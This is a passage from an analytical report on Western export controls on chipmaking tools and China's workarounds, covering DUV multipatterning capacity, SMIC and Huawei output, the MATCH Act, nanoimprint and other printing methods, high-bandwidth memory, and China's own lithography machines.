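Governments were slower to restrict immersion DUV machines, which chipmakers were already using as an alternative to EUV. Low and colleagues note that TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018, a year before commercial production with EUV started. It printed them by multipatterning on immersion DUV machines. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States put the leading immersion machines on their control lists in 2023, about five years after TSMC's 7 nm production began. Many Chinese factories can still buy some models.

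### Why one layer needs several passes

In one exposure, an immersion machine can print neither lines nor gaps narrower than 38 nm, so the lines can repeat no more closely than about every 76 nm, but the tightest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats about every 40 nm.

Multipatterning divides a layer's pattern between two or more masks. If the layer consists of parallel lines, the first mask carries every second line, which leaves enough space for the machine to print them cleanly. The factory etches those lines into the wafer, applies a fresh light-sensitive coating, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. If two passes are not enough, it can use three or four. In another version, the machine prints coarse guide lines once, and later steps turn each into two finer lines. The factory then usually needs extra exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit has a break. An EUV machine can print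 many of these layers in a single pass.

Every extra pass takes time on the lithography machine, and on the machines that coat, etch, clean and inspect the wafer between passes.

Extra passes also demand more accurate alignment. When a machine prints all the lines of a layer at once, a small shift moves them together without changing their spacing, but when it prints them in two passes, any error between the passes changes the spacing. If the gaps should be 20 nm wide and the second set of lines lands 2.4 nm to one side, half the gaps shrink to 17.6 nm and the other half widen to 22.4 nm. Lines that are too close can interfere with each other or short-circuit. This is why the differences between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules on overlay, or alignment accuracy, matter so much.

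Yield also falls, because each pass is another chance for a dust particle or a misplaced line to ruin a chip. A chip works only if every layer works, so the losses compound.

### How much capacity the extra passes use up

Printing advanced chips on older machines takes extra machine time because some layers have to be exposed more than once. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and that an immersion machine has to expose about a dozen critical layers two or four times each. It puts the output of the immersion machines that China mostly buys at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower rate, a machine running nonstop would make about 2.4 million passes a year. The institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of these machines in 2024, which together could make about 216 million passes a year.

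The table takes 80 steps and 12 critical layers, and assumes that the factory prints every layer on these machines.

| Exposures for each critical layer | Passes per wafer | Wafers a year from 90 machines |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 2.7 million |
| Two | 92 | 2.3 million |
| Four | 116 | 1.9 million |

Quadrupling the exposures on the 12 critical layers cuts the fleet's output by only 31 percent, because the other 68 layers still need one pass each. A factory with EUV machines would print the critical layers on those and use immersion machines for the other 68, so a factory without EUV needs 1.7 times as many immersion passes per wafer. This is within the institute's own estimate of one and a half to two times.

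The wafer counts are upper limits because they assume the machines run all year without stopping. The institute says the 90 machines could sustain "several million" 7 nm wafers, which looks high unless the factories print many of the easier layers on other equipment. But even a much lower figure would be more than Huawei needs for AI. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, is the main customer for advanced chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size these machines can print. If only a fifth of those chips worked, Huawei's target of 1.6 million processor chips for 2026 would take about 133,000 wafers, or 7 percent of the lowest figure in the table.

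Scanner time is therefore unlikely to limit Huawei this year. Chinese companies also use immersion machines for ordinary chips, and SMIC makes phone processors on its advanced lines. The American Enterprise Institute itself lists memory and packaging (assembling processors and memory into one unit) as bottlenecks alongside processor manufacturing.

### SMIC's chips

In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, identified a 7 nm chip from SMIC in a Bitcoin mining machine. A mining chip repeats one small circuit many times, so it is easier to make than a phone processor. Still, three years after the Dutch refusal, SMIC's chip was being sold commercially and had been made without EUV. Khan had written in 2021 that the refusal would hold Chinese factories at 7 nm, so SMIC had reached but not yet passed the limit he predicted. The American rule of October 2022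 was meant to move that limit back to 16 nm.

In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. Raimondo told Congress the next month that she had no evidence China could make such chips at scale, and for AI chips the later evidence mostly supports her. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators (processors built for AI work) in 2025. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of them used chips that TSMC had made and that China had imported before American sanctions took effect.

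Claims about 5 nm need more care because node names no longer describe a measurable feature. In December 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor with a newer process, denser than its 7 nm process but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. If that counts as a 5 nm chip, first output came six years after the refusal. Low and colleagues still give 7 nm as China's most advanced node and think China cannot effectively go further without EUV; TSMC is making 2 nm chips.

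The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. The first figure probably refers to the cost of a wafer, because a yield that low would raise the cost of a working chip by much more. If SMIC's wafers cost 50 percent more and its yield were 20 percent, against 80 percent for TSMC on a similar chip, each working SMIC chip would cost six times as much as TSMC's. A company competing in an open market could not accept that cost, but SMIC and Huawei have accepted it because Huawei cannot buy the chips elsewhere.

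Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor chips, so the company's 2026 target of 1.6 million chips would make about 800,000 accelerators, the same number it shipped in 2025. Meeting the target would keep the supply of accelerators level, with SMIC making the chips that used to come from TSMC. That would still be a very large increase in Chinese production.

Whether China has reached volume output depends on the threshold. In 2025, Huawei would have passed the upper end of Barnett's range for the number of chips in a single training run if as few as one in eight of its accelerators had used SMIC chips. A real run would need more of Huawei's chips, though, because they are slower than the best American ones. By share of output, China is still far behind.

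### Imports before the rules tightened

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to a congressional report that Low and colleagues cite. That count probably covers only immersion machines, because ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone and Chinese buyers accounted for more than a third of its revenue. If so, and if the American Enterprise Institute is right that China bought 90 machines in 2024, about half of the four-year total arrived that year.

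The timing of Chinese purchases suggests stockpiling. The United States announced its broad controls in October 2022, but the Netherlands did not extend its licensing to the less accurate immersion machines until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute calls this a two-year window for Chinese companies to buy. Chinese buyers bought 70 percent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024. Total Chinese purchases that year from the five largest American and allied equipment makers were $38 billion, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

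According to CNAS, current rules bar sales of the most advanced immersion machines to all of China, but bar sales of less advanced ones only to named companies. Most Chinese chipmakers can still buy the less advanced machines, and the named companies can keep using those they bought earlier. Low and colleagues identify an older ASML model, the NXT:1980Di, as the main machine still available. SMIC depends on such imports to add 7 nm capacity because China does not yet have a domestic immersion machine good enough for the work, although SMIC is testing one.

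### Upgrades and servicing

In December 2024, the American government tried to limit upgrades to DUV machines by restricting software that would let them do more precise multipatterning. The new rule also covered some equipment that factories use at many nodes and, according to The Next Web, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. The American Enterprise Institute considers these measures useful but insufficient, since China already had the machines and its engineers can write their own software.

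ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security updated its chip rules every year from 2022 but has made no substantive change since December 2024. The Trump administration has been reluctant to tighten the rules and has considered relaxing some.

ASML's immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often sends its own staff to do it in China, despite American pressure on the Dutch government to stop this. CNAS says regular service could extend a machine's life to 30 years, and that without it, China's fleet would deteriorate significantly within a year.

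The one-year estimate is uncertain. CNAS bases the six-month interval on one expert's view, and says that only ASML can do the work. But China has several hundred DUV machines, and on the figures above Huawei's AI chips need only a small part of their capacity. China could prioritize those chips by assigning its best engineers to a few factories and taking spare parts from machines elsewhere. A service ban would probably hurt production of ordinary chips sooner than that of AI chips.

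A ban on new sales would take even longer to affect AI chips, since the machines China already owns could print far more of them than Huawei plans to make. The ban would matter more later, as machines wear out and Huawei's targets grow. The American Enterprise Institute and CNAS treat access to older machines as the main gap in the controls, and they may be right over five or ten years. Judging by their own numbers, though, yield and memory seem to restrict China more in the short term.

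### What the two think tanks propose

Besides limits based on a machine's performance, the American Enterprise Institute wants a countrywide presumption of denial, under which officials would by default refuse exports of advanced lithography machines to China, whether or not the buyer is on a list of named companies. It also wants to stop ASML and other allied companies from servicing machines in China that can make near-frontier chips.

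The institute says its performance limits would exempt many DUV machines and restrict only those suitable for advanced chips. But a factory can use the same immersion machine to make 28 nm chips for cars and, with more passes, 7 nm processors. A limit on machines that can make the processors therefore also covers machines bought to make car chips, and the seller cannot know which the buyer will make. Britain faced the same problem with inverters in 1978.

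CNAS wants export controls to cover all immersion machines, starting with diplomacy. It would bring Germany and South Korea into the existing arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan, because Germany supplies the optics and South Korea supplies the high-bandwidth memory. It argues that a legal basis already exists for ending service at advanced Chinese factories, because they have probably acquired equipment in breach of American rules and have made chips for Huawei.

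If the allies refuse, both think tanks would have Washington act alone, as a last resort, through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. The American Enterprise Institute points out that ASML's light sources come from Cymer in California, which gives the American government another way to control ASML's products.

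### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress included several of these ideas in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's report, published on 21 April, presents its proposals as an addition to the bill.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to anywhere in China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would also cover servicing and give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would expand the foreign direct product rule. The draft text mentions SMIC, Huawei, the contract manufacturer Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC,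 and several Chinese equipment makers. Putting the restrictions in a statute would prevent a president from lifting them as part of a trade deal, which is possible when they are set by regulation.

The bill has a commercial motive as well as a security one. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the bill's stated purpose includes ending a disadvantage for American producers, who lose sales in China that foreign competitors can still make. These lost sales give American toolmakers a reason to support restrictions on ASML and its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon.

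The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, TrendForce reports. Its sponsors dropped some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but they kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines (Reuters, *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*). By mid-July senators were planning to add it to the annual defence bill along with two measures on AI chips (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks). That would improve its chances, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Beijing objected within days, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the plan a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

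### The case against it

ASML declined to comment to Reuters. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Chinese customers now account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, down from more than a third in 2024.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported on 18 November (*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Eight days later the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked Congress not to pass the bill in its present form (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, argues that it goes too far and would damage European industry (Stan,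 *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

These objections are about who decides and who pays, and they don't settle what immersion machines can do in Chinese factories. The think tanks concede much of the point about costs. CNAS admits that allied companies would bear the losses while American chipmakers and AI companies gained from weaker Chinese competition. It considers the losses justified for all the allies, but that is an easier position for a Washington think tank to take than for ASML, a Dutch company that would bear some of them. Both think tanks also expect China to retaliate.

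Another objection is that a ban would speed up China's work on its own machines. CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips for more than a decade and will continue whatever the allies do. That is probably true of the government, but as long as SMIC can buy a reliable ASML machine, it has little commercial reason to rely on an unproven Chinese one. Low and colleagues stress that a new lithography machine becomes commercially useful only after its maker and the chip factories have worked on it together for a long time. A complete ban would push SMIC to start that work sooner. But CNAS argues that losing ASML's service would slow the work, because China has few experienced lithography engineers and would need them to keep old machines running. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

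The bill's chances were still uncertain in early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the MATCH Act too broad and said Congress might not finish revising it in time for this year's defence bill. Gallego still expected enough support for further limits on chip technology. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Even if Congress passes the bill by the end of the year, the 150-day period in the April version would give the allies until late May 2027 to adopt their own controls.

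## Nanoimprint, other printing methods and stacked older chips

Chinese factories that use multipatterning still depend on imported scanners that ASML's engineers help to maintain. Engineers have worked for decades on several ways to print fine patterns without those scanners, but no chipmaker yet uses any of them to make AI processors in volume. Huawei has made more progress by linking many weaker processors together instead of changing how they are printed, though this has made it more dependent on high-bandwidth memory.

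### Canon's stamp

A nanoimprint machine deposits droplets of liquid resin on a small area of the wafer, lowers a quartz stamp that carries the pattern, hardens the resin with a flash of ultraviolet light, lifts the stamp and moves to the next area. Since no lens forms the image, the level of detail depends on how finely the maker can carve the stamp, not on the wavelength of light. In principle, nanoimprint can therefore match or exceed EUV's resolution.

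Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, trace the most promising version of nanoimprint to a 1996 invention. In 2014, a few years after giving up on EUV, Canon bought the company developing it. Canon released its machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, on 13 October 2023 and shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a semiconductor consortium, in September 2024 (Canon, 2024).

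| | Canon nanoimprint, set of four units | ASML EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed | 100 wafers an hour | 220 wafers an hour |
| Power | About 100 kilowatts | More than 1,000 kilowatts |
| Wafers printed before the stamp or mask wears out | About 50, by customers' accounts | Well over 100,000 |

Koch and Patel estimate that the set costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner and, allowing for its lower speed, prints a wafer for a quarter of the cost. Their estimate excludes the cost of the stamps.

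### Why chipmakers have held back

The raised features on a stamp are thousands of times thinner than a hair, and they break. One printing unit handles 25 wafers an hour, so a stamp that lasts 50 wafers wears out in two hours, and four units running all day would use 48 stamps to print a single layer. Canon claims a life more than ten times longer. A stamp that lasted 500 wafers would wear out in 20 hours, which is still short because the factory needs to check each stamp before using it, as any flaw is copied into every chip the stamp prints. Koch and Patel say that inspecting a stamp takes about as long as using it up. A factory that checked every stamp would need one inspection machine for each printing unit, and equipping one modern factory this way would take roughly a year's world output of those machines.

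Stamps are also hard to make. A scanner shrinks the image of its mask fourfold, so the smallest features on an advanced mask are about 40 nm wide. A stamp has to carry its pattern at actual size, so its features for critical layers are closer to 20 nm.

Figures for defects are scarce. Patsnap, a patent-data company, gives about one defect per square centimetre for Canon's pilot machine of 2015 and 2016. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that escape them is

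share without a defect = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

The largest chip the machine can print measures 26 by 33 mm, or about 8.6 square centimetres. At one defect per square centimetre, only about one such chip in 5,000 would get through a single layer without a defect. A memory chip a twelfth of that size would do so about half the time, and memory makers can build in spare cells to replace faulty ones. This is the main reason memory is the likelier first use for nanoimprint. Canon has probably cut the defect rate since then, and its speed and alignment have improved. But the same early figures put stamp life below 100 wafers, so by customers' accounts it has hardly changed in a decade.

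Alignment is another obstacle. Canon specifies an accuracy of 4 nm, which Koch and Patel call about four times too loose for the critical layers of advanced chips. It is also looser than the 2.4 nm threshold for American controls on immersion scanners. Koch and Patel think Canon can fix this, though perhaps only with major changes to the machine, but they see no clear way to make the stamps last.

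The memory makers Kioxia and Micron have both tried the nanoimprint machine. They would gain from a cheap alternative to EUV, which makes their criticism more credible. One of their conference presentations called defects "the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". They have also suggested that features below 20 nm would need more than one printing step, which would reduce nanoimprint's advantage over multipatterning.

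Nanoimprint research continued in 2026 without a breakthrough. In June, Canon, Kioxia and Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company that makes stamps, were still researching the process together, with trials at some production sites, according to DigitalToday's *China produces photonic chip wafers without ASML equipment*. Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates* reports that Dai Nippon Printing aims to mass-produce stamps for 1.4 nm chips in 2027.

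Canon's nearest new product from this work flattens wafers rather than printing circuits. In January Canon (2026) described pressing a flat glass plate onto a wafer to level its surface to within 5 nm, which helps a factory add the next layer with conventional machines. In February Canon (2026) said it hoped to sell the equipment in 2027.

### Prinano

Canon's chief executive has confirmed that export controls on nanoimprint tools prevent the company from freely selling its machine to China. Prinano, a Chinese company founded in 2017, is building its own. van Gerven (2025), in *China’s Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*, reported that Prinano delivered its first machine in August 2025, with a resolution reportedly comparable to Canon's. The customer makes specialty chips. TrendForce relayed a report that the machine suits storage memory with simple, repetitive patterns,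 but that nanoimprint is too slow and ill-suited for complex processors.

In June 2026 Prinano claimed to have validated mass production of photonic chips, which carry signals as light, on 8-inch wafers without DUV machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026). It also claimed a 90 percent cost saving. Even if both claims are right, this is still some way from making an AI processor, because photonic chips generally use much coarser features and advanced chip factories use 12-inch wafers, which have more than twice the area. DigitalToday notes that Prinano has not yet given enough data on yield, output and schedule for outsiders to judge the result. Its machines could matter sooner for storage chips, which China already makes in quantity.

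### Electron beams

Electron-beam writers need no mask and print finer detail than any scanner. Chipmakers already depend on them to make scanner masks and the master stamps for nanoimprint. Suppliers include IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan.

Machines that write patterns directly on the wafer are slow. Koch and Patel estimate that writing one modern mask takes eight hours or more. The pattern on a mask covers about a fifth of the area of a 12-inch wafer, so at the same pace a machine would need about 40 hours to write one layer of one wafer. An EUV scanner does it in about 16 seconds. A machine a hundred times faster than today's mask writers would still take about 25 minutes.

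Mapper, a Dutch company, spent years trying to speed up electron-beam lithography by running thousands of beams at once. It went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. In 2025 Zhejiang University announced an electron-beam machine that its developers say can draw lines 8 nm wide. It could help Chinese researchers test designs without paying for masks, but it would probably be too slow to make chips for an AI training run, which needs tens of thousands of processors with dozens of layers each.

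### Self-assembly

Directed self-assembly uses long molecules made of two parts that repel each other but are bonded together. When the molecules are spread in a thin film and heated, they form regular stripes or dots. The factory first prints a coarse guide pattern with an ordinary scanner, and the molecules fill in finer lines between the guides. The research centre imec in Belgium, Intel and several materials companies have worked on it. Researchers have made stripes that repeat every 20 to 30 nm, compared with about 76 nm for a single immersion exposure.

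In self-assembly, some molecules settle in the wrong arrangement, and published defect counts have generally stayed too high for large processors. The method also makes only regular patterns, so a factory needs further printing steps to turn stripes into a circuit. Intel has studied it mainly as a way to smooth rough patterns that an EUV machine has already printed. A chipmaker without EUV could use self-assembly to reduce the number of immersion passes, but it would still need the scanners.

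### X-rays and accelerators

X-rays have wavelengths far shorter than EUV's 13.5 nm and can in principle print much finer features. They are also much harder to focus, so the method companies pursued in the 1980s and 1990s used no lens. It held an actual-size mask just above the wafer, which made the masks as hard to produce as nanoimprint stamps are now. It also needed a particle accelerator as the light source. SEMATECH's task force ranked X-rays above EUV in 1997, but the industry dropped them within a few years.

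Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, publicly revived the idea in October 2025, when it announced that it had raised $100 million. It says that its accelerator-based X-ray machine matches the resolution of ASML's newest EUV scanners and has printed features of 12 nm. It plans to run its own chip factories instead of selling machines, and to begin production in 2028. By the end of the decade it aims to bring the cost of an advanced wafer down towards $10,000, when it expects other makers' wafers to cost about $100,000. These are the company's own claims, and the results it showed at the time were test patterns, not working chips. Good resolution on a test pattern is little evidence of accurate alignment, low defect rates or high speed, the areas where nanoimprint has struggled.

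If Substrate succeeds, ASML will lose its monopoly, but the new supplier will be subject to American export law. Success would weaken the controls on China only indirectly, by showing others that the approach works.

Other groups want an accelerator only as a brighter source of EUV light. The American start-up xLight plans to feed its light into scanners like ASML's, and in December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in it. Researchers from Beijing's Tsinghua University published an experiment on a related type of source in 2021. Either source would replace the laser and the tin droplets, but a country cut off from ASML would still need the mirrors, which only Zeiss supplies.

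### More processors instead of finer ones

A company that cannot print smaller transistors can use more of the larger ones. Without a new printing method, it can put several processor chips in one package, stack circuits on top of each other, or connect many packages so that they work as one computer.

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator already combines two processor chips. In May 2026 the company published what it calls the Tao law, a programme for raising performance by "folding" a processor's circuits into layers, which shortens the distance signals travel. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese business newspaper *National Business Daily*, says that Huawei will present a paper on folding in a flagship phone chip at a conference in February 2027. Each extra layer still uses wafer area at SMIC, where yields are low, and stacked circuits are harder to cool.

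Huawei's main example of linking packages is the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of the 910C accelerators by optical cable across 16 racks. Huawei has installed it at its data centres in Wuhu, in eastern China, according to TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. It is usually compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell accelerators. The figures below come from TechRadar, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and an analysis by the consultancy Fab Economics in GIXtools' *Huawei showcases CloudMatrix 384 AI system to rival Nvidia’s flagship*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

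| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed of the system | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Peak speed per accelerator | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory per accelerator | 128 GB | 192 GB |
| High-bandwidth memory in the system | About 49,000 GB | About 14,000 GB |
| Rate of data flow from memory (Nvidia = 1) | 2.1 | 1 |
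| Power (Nvidia = 1) | 4.1 | 1 |
| Power per calculation (Nvidia = 1) | 2.5 | 1 |

Each Huawei accelerator is about a third as fast as Nvidia's, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many, so it is two-thirds faster overall. The system's large memory is an advantage because AI models too big to fit in a few accelerators have to be spread over many.

CloudMatrix uses more electricity than the Nvidia system for the same computing power. A data centre with enough power for 100 of the Nvidia systems would have 18,000 petaflops, while the same power would run 24 CloudMatrix systems with a total of 7,200 petaflops. China can probably find the extra electricity more easily than most countries, and SemiAnalysis considers the design well suited to China's strengths in networking equipment. But Huawei falls further behind with each new Nvidia generation unless SMIC or the folding method makes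 its individual processors faster.

These are peak speeds, which real work rarely reaches, and a system with five times as many parts has more connections that can slow down or fail. A paper by Huawei researchers reports that the system outperformed Nvidia's processors on a large language model. However, a Huawei scientist said the purpose was "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, so independent tests would be better evidence. TSMC made the processor chips in most of the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025, so the system is better evidence of what Huawei can do with 7 nm chips than of how many SMIC can supply.

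### Why the pressure moves to memory

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data through thousands of connections. Each accelerator needs its own stacks, so a company that makes up for slow processors by using more of them also needs more HBM.

Huawei's CloudMatrix system has about 164 GB of high-bandwidth memory per petaflop, roughly twice the 77 GB in Nvidia's system. If all 800,000 accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 had been 910Cs, they would have held about 100 million GB. Nvidia could have delivered the same peak speed with 250,000 accelerators and 48 million GB. Huawei's memory was of an older generation, though, and easier to make.

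Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are nearly as concentrated as those in lithography. SK Hynix of South Korea took 50 percent of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The American rule of December 2024 restricts their sales to China, including sales by the two Korean companies of HBM made with American technology. The rule is a capability-based control that limits how fast a stack can move data for its size, so it would cover a new design from any maker.

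The rule came more than two years after the October 2022 American controls on AI processors, even though leading AI processors had used this kind of memory since the mid-2010s. Buyers therefore had time to prepare, as they did with the less accurate immersion scanners. According to a report reposted on SemiWiki (2026), a chip industry forum, Huawei has relied on Samsung memory it stockpiled before the controls, and memory limits its output more than processor chips do.

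By late 2026 the shortage was affecting customers. Huawei had told some of them to find their own memory, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

### How far Chinese memory makers have come

CXMT, founded in 2016, is China's largest maker of ordinary working memory and the fourth largest in the world, with 10 percent of worldwide revenue. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides it into the memory chips, a base chip that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that binds the chips together. CXMT faces different obstacles with each part.

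CXMT began work on HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use, as early as 2024. By October 2025 it had reportedly sent Huawei samples of the previous generation, HBM3, made on a 16 nm process, according to Digitimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. The American end-use rule of 2022 was meant to keep Chinese factories from making such memory at 18 nm or below. Analysts then put CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. It planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, but that January TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical problems and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying it. A smaller company, JHICC, had improved its yields on the older HBM2E but still made little of it.

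In October 2026 two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable. SK Hynix manages about 70 percent. In tests CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and one of the two people expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT was going ahead because its customers could not get enough memory elsewhere, much as Huawei accepts SMIC's costly processors.

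Small losses at each step can produce a low yield for the whole stack. If a stack has eight memory chips and all the losses occur in adding them one at a time, a yield of 25 percent means that each addition succeeds about 84 percent of the time, and a yield of 70 percent means about 96 percent. In practice, losses also come from the memory chips themselves, which CXMT has to print without EUV. Still, the arithmetic suggests that yields could rise quickly if CXMT improves its assembly. Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, are developing machines for that work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

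Huawei is also designing its own memory and has announced two types for its Ascend 950 accelerators. The cheaper one is for reading a user's request, and the faster one, with 144 GB and a data rate of 4,000 GB a second, is for training and for writing the answer. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator reaches 8,000 GB a second. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that Huawei was shipping its own memory without naming who makes it, and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume.

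Another Huawei design, due for presentation on 16 February 2027, joins five whole wafers directly to one another and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the newest international standard. 王 says it is unclear whether this design is related to the Ascend memory. Joining whole wafers makes dense connections possible, but the manufacturer can no longer discard bad chips before stacking them. If 80 percent of the chips on each wafer worked and the faults fell at random, only about a third of the five-layer stacks would contain no bad chips, before any losses from the joining.

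The memory control of December 2024 held for less than a year if measured by first output, since CXMT was sending out HBM3 samples by October 2025. It has held for two years so far if measured by volume output, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could come in 2027, about three years after the control. CXMT could be delayed further if the allies restrict its equipment, because it depends on the same immersion scanners as SMIC.

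## China's own lithography machines, and the forecasts

A Chinese immersion scanner good enough to replace the ones that SMIC and CXMT buy from ASML would weaken the controls on both processors and memory. A Chinese EUV scanner would end the chokepoint that the Dutch refusal of 2019 created. A state-owned company is now producing a few immersion machines, and a government project has built an EUV prototype. Forecasts of when either type will supply factories in volume differ by a decade or more, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

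### Immersion machines from Shanghai

On 27 July 2026 the news site The Information reported that an unnamed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. It has taken on engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state's main lithography company since 2002, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up founded in 2022 with links to Huawei.

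Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that chip factories had started checking them on the production line. A day earlier, Reuters had reported only that deliveries were expected during 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* still described the first machines as due that year, so DIGITIMES may have counted planned deliveries as completed ones.

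The machine is for the 28 nm node. Tom's Hardware reports that it could make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, as SMIC already does with ASML's machines. But the *Financial Times* compared Yuliangsheng's design with the NXT:1950i, an ASML model from about 2008. Low and colleagues think a machine of that class would still be some way from making 7 nm chips in volume. Much depends on overlay, and Aishengna has not published a figure for it.

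ASML supplied 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to fnnews (2026), so Aishengna's plans equal 4 percent of that number in 2026 and 15 percent in 2027. These percentages understate what 20 machines could do for AI chips. If they ran at half the speed of the ASML models that China mostly buys, each would make about 1.2 million passes a year, and the 20 together about 24 million. At 116 passes per wafer, which allows four exposures for every critical layer, that is enough for about 200,000 wafers a year. Huawei's target for 2026 would take about 133,000 wafers if only a fifth of the chips worked.

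The calculation assumes that the machines never stop and, more importantly, that they align layers well enough to make 7 nm chips. JP Morgan's analysts wrote the day after the first report that building a handful of machines was different from building machines that could maintain yield, overlay and speed over thousands of wafers.

China's machines also still rely on Japan for many critical components, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output planned for 2026 to delays at Japanese suppliers. Export controls on components could therefore limit China's production of its own machines. Factories also need light-sensitive coatings for the wafers, and *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the kind that immersion machines use.

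SMEE claims to have gone further in replacing foreign parts. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that the company had shown new machines for printing wafers and said that more than 90 percent of their key components were made in China. SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It built a prototype 90 nm scanner in 2011, but Low and colleagues found that sales had been negligible. In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. Two years later SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with 110 nm resolution, about three times as coarse as that of an ordinary immersion machine.

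### An EUV prototype and a 15-watt light source

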